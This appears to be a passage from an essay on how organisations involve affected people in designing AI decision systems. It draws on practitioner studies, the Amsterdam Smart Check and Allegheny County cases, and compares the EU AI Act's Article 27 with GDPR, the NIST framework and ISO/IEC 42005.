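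From the start, people saw no reason to discuss automated decisions in the abstract, so brokers showed them working models. This helped people imagine what a model could do, but also made them less likely to suggest doing without one. When participants labelled data, some wanted to talk about their community's problems and became frustrated as the conversation narrowed to the categories the model needed.

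Most brokers found model development the hardest stage to involve stakeholders in, and several said that dependable tools for doing so don't exist. Some doubted that involvement at this stage mattered much, because the labelled data largely determines what the model will do. They preferred to involve people in evaluation, where judging whether a system works requires no mathematics. In several projects in Africa, Asia and Latin America, local experts decided during evaluation whether a model improved on existing systems and was ready for use. This gave them real power over the system, but only after the main design choices had been made.

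The brokers also found non-users harder to involve than users. One broker who worked on a diagnostic tool said patients were nowhere near taking part in developing the algorithm. Another asked whether someone who only consumes a product needs to be included at all.

Even when a team knows what people value, colleagues have to agree on what to do about it. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, interviewed 23 practitioners at ten organisations about how they do this. In some teams, a few volunteers promoted values such as fairness on top of their normal jobs, often without recognition. In others, management chose the values in advance. One engineer said the ethics had already been "cleared" by the time a project reached him.

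Both kinds of team favored familiar values. Eighteen of the 23 were comfortable discussing privacy and security, for which their companies already had specialists and procedures. Teams tended to postpone values that were new to them or had no standard measure. A team building the loan model would therefore be more likely to address an applicant's wish to keep her data private than her wish not to be treated as a typical ski instructor.

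Agreement within the team wasn't always enough. One team was building a model to automate street lighting and wanted to give priority to areas with high crime. The client objected that vandals there would damage the lights again and create a backlog of repairs. The client's approvals took so long that the team gave up. The client may have been right about the vandalism, but according to the team's manager's account, neither side mentioned what residents wanted.

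The practitioners had found some remedies, such as role-playing a colleague's values, visiting the communities concerned and booking half an hour with an expert. These make it easier to raise a value early. A fairness problem found late can force a team to rebuild the model from new data, which gives the team a strong reason not to look for such problems.

### Systems that changed or stopped

Asking people did change some systems. The blood donation project in Rukum comes close to the ideal comparison, because the team had planned an app for donors before it visited and built a system run through ward leaders afterwards. One of Varanasi and Goyal's interviewees worked on a financial product whose team had added many explanations of the model's output for transparency. Users' feedback showed that too many explanations made people trust the feature too much.

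Like the Māori speakers, the people these teams listened to had something the teams needed. The blood donation system could not work without ward leaders to contact donors, and a financial product needs users.

Other reported successes are harder to interpret. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists eight participatory projects and their outcomes. In one, patients, clinicians and ethicists examined AI systems for healthcare, identified risks of bias and improved accountability, though they were short of resources. Identifying risks is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone changed the systems in response.

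People can also stop a system, as parents and teachers did in St. Paul. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) sorts the reasons organisations abandon AI systems, or never build them, into six categories. One is stakeholder feedback, which covers both invited comments and uninvited resistance from employees, users, data subjects, activists and others. The other five are ethical concerns, development problems, organisational changes, lack of resources and legal worries.

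Chappidi and Singh collected real cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. They found that organisations often abandoned systems for reasons unrelated to ethics. CarCorp, for instance, stopped its project because its models didn't work well enough. So when an organisation drops a system after a protest, the protest may be only part of the reason. They also describe an earlier study of 40 publicly known cases, which identified six common stages in campaigns against an algorithm. Cases that ended in abandonment can't show how many similar campaigns failed.

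A test can also stop a system, as happened with Amsterdam's Smart Check, a tool meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. A joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw reported that the city followed recommended practice and spent a great deal of time and money trying to make the tool fair. But a pilot on real applications found it neither fair nor effective. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government record, gives September 2023 as the tool's end date. It also lists three assessments, including one on data protection and one on human rights, though these did not keep the tool from being used on real people's applications.

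Officials can't easily guess what welfare recipients think of AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which people who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded accurate guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly. A team that consults the general public about a welfare system could therefore misjudge the views of the people it affects most.

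### What the rules require

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act is the rule that best fits the imaginary bank. It applies to organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, to life and health insurers that use it to assess risks and set prices, and to public bodies and private providers of public services that use most other kinds of high-risk AI. They must assess such a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it.

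The assessment has to describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, which categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. It also covers human oversight and what the organisation will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The organisation then reports the results to a supervisory authority.

The article doesn't require the bank to talk to anyone in the groups the bank names. An explanatory passage elsewhere in the Act suggests that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but it isn't binding. The bank could probably also satisfy the article by naming "loan applicants" as a single group. Because the duty only has to be met before first use, the bank could meet it after choosing the label and training the model.

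Article 27 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

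Kallina and colleagues quote a stronger passage from the Act, about promoting "stakeholders' participation" in design, but it concerns voluntary codes of conduct. The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to a duty to consult. An organisation that has to assess a risky use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". At the bank, these people would include applicants as well as past borrowers, though the bank makes the first judgement about what is appropriate.

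In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. In Map, one of its four functions, an organisation describes the system's purpose, setting and users, and its possible effects on individuals and communities. The organisation should also engage regularly with "relevant AI actors" and have a way to use their feedback. What it learns should help it decide whether to go ahead with the system. This process starts earlier and is more ambitious than the one in Article 27, but the organisation chooses which actors are relevant and faces no penalty under the framework for ignoring them.

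ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, gives guidance on assessing how AI systems affect individuals, groups and society. It recommends documenting who has an interest in the system, including those it directly affects, along with the likely benefits and harms.

| | Binding? | Name affected groups? | Consult them? | Act on what they say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27, EU AI Act | Yes, for the organisations it covers | Required | Suggested in a non-binding passage | Not required |
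| Map function, NIST framework | No | Recommended, as part of describing impacts | Recommended, for "relevant" actors | Recommends integrating feedback but leaves the decision to the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | No | Recommended | Left to the organisation | Not required |

Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, proposed a process for the Council of Europe in which a project team identifies stakeholders, considers how its own background affects its view, and chooses how to involve the stakeholders. Together, the team and the stakeholders judge the severity of possible harms and plan how to reduce them. The team later reports back to the stakeholders. Stakeholders would take part in the assessment itself, though the team still decides how much engagement is proportionate to the risk.

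A process that is thorough on paper can also leave out the main objection. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents about the model that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses in child welfare. The county's four-year process included an outside ethical review and two evaluations, and the county presented it as a model of responsible governance. In 2019, researchers had recorded a challenge to the model from affected families, but no official document mentions the county receiving, considering or rejecting it. A 2024 evaluation measured the model's accuracy and racial disparities in staff's choice of cases to investigate, but it could not address whether treating poverty as a sign of risk is harmful in itself.

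Officials may have discussed the families' challenge without writing the discussion down, but in that case the families have no way to find out why their challenge failed. *The urban right to AI* argues that participation in city projects should begin with commissioning and procurement, before objectives and data are fixed.

### Weak methods or weak incentives

Companies may involve so few of the people they affect because they lack good methods or because they have little reason to try. Better guidance would help teams that want to involve people but don't know how. It would do little where managers would prefer not to hear what those people think.

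Company staff in *RelAItionship Building* (2025) wanted both clearer guidance and incentives to follow it. Cooper and Zafiroglu's study is the best evidence that methods are weak, because its brokers wanted to share power and still struggled to involve people in model development. Only 7% of Kallina's respondents used any tool to support their work with stakeholders, but that could mean either that good tools are scarce or that few people look for them.

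None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with users, although users are within reach and need no statistics to discuss what a system should be for. Weak methods can't easily explain that, and no method would have helped the practitioner who was sent back for a different answer. This is a better test of the role of incentives than comparing how many companies in Kallina's survey involved users with how many involved the public. Most managed to involve users and few involved the public, but users are also easier to find.

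Kallina and colleagues compared 58 respondents who built systems for regulated industries with 62 who didn't. Legal or compliance teams took part in 59% of the regulated cases and 29% of the others, outside risk assessors in 17% and 2%, and the public in 3% and 5%. People affected by a system who didn't use it took part in 17% of the regulated cases and 5% of the others, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for making 15 comparisons. Regulated industries differ from others in many ways, so rules may not have caused these differences. But the figures fit the idea that companies involve the people whom rules give them a reason to involve, who so far have mostly been lawyers and auditors.

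Incentives therefore seem to explain whom companies ask, and how early, better than methods do. Methods matter more once a team is willing to listen, because the team still has to turn what people say into a label, a threshold or a rule. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, argues that practitioners need training, money and time, but that individual advocates can't be expected to bring about the change without their organisations.

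Kallina and colleagues propose a legal remedy for the timing problem. A company would have to report, at the start of a project, how it had agreed the system's purpose with the people affected, especially those most at risk. The bank would then have to talk to seasonal workers before it chose the label. If it also had to record its original plan, the changes they requested and its reasons for refusing any of them, the charity could challenge those reasons, and researchers could finally compare what the bank meant to build with what it built.
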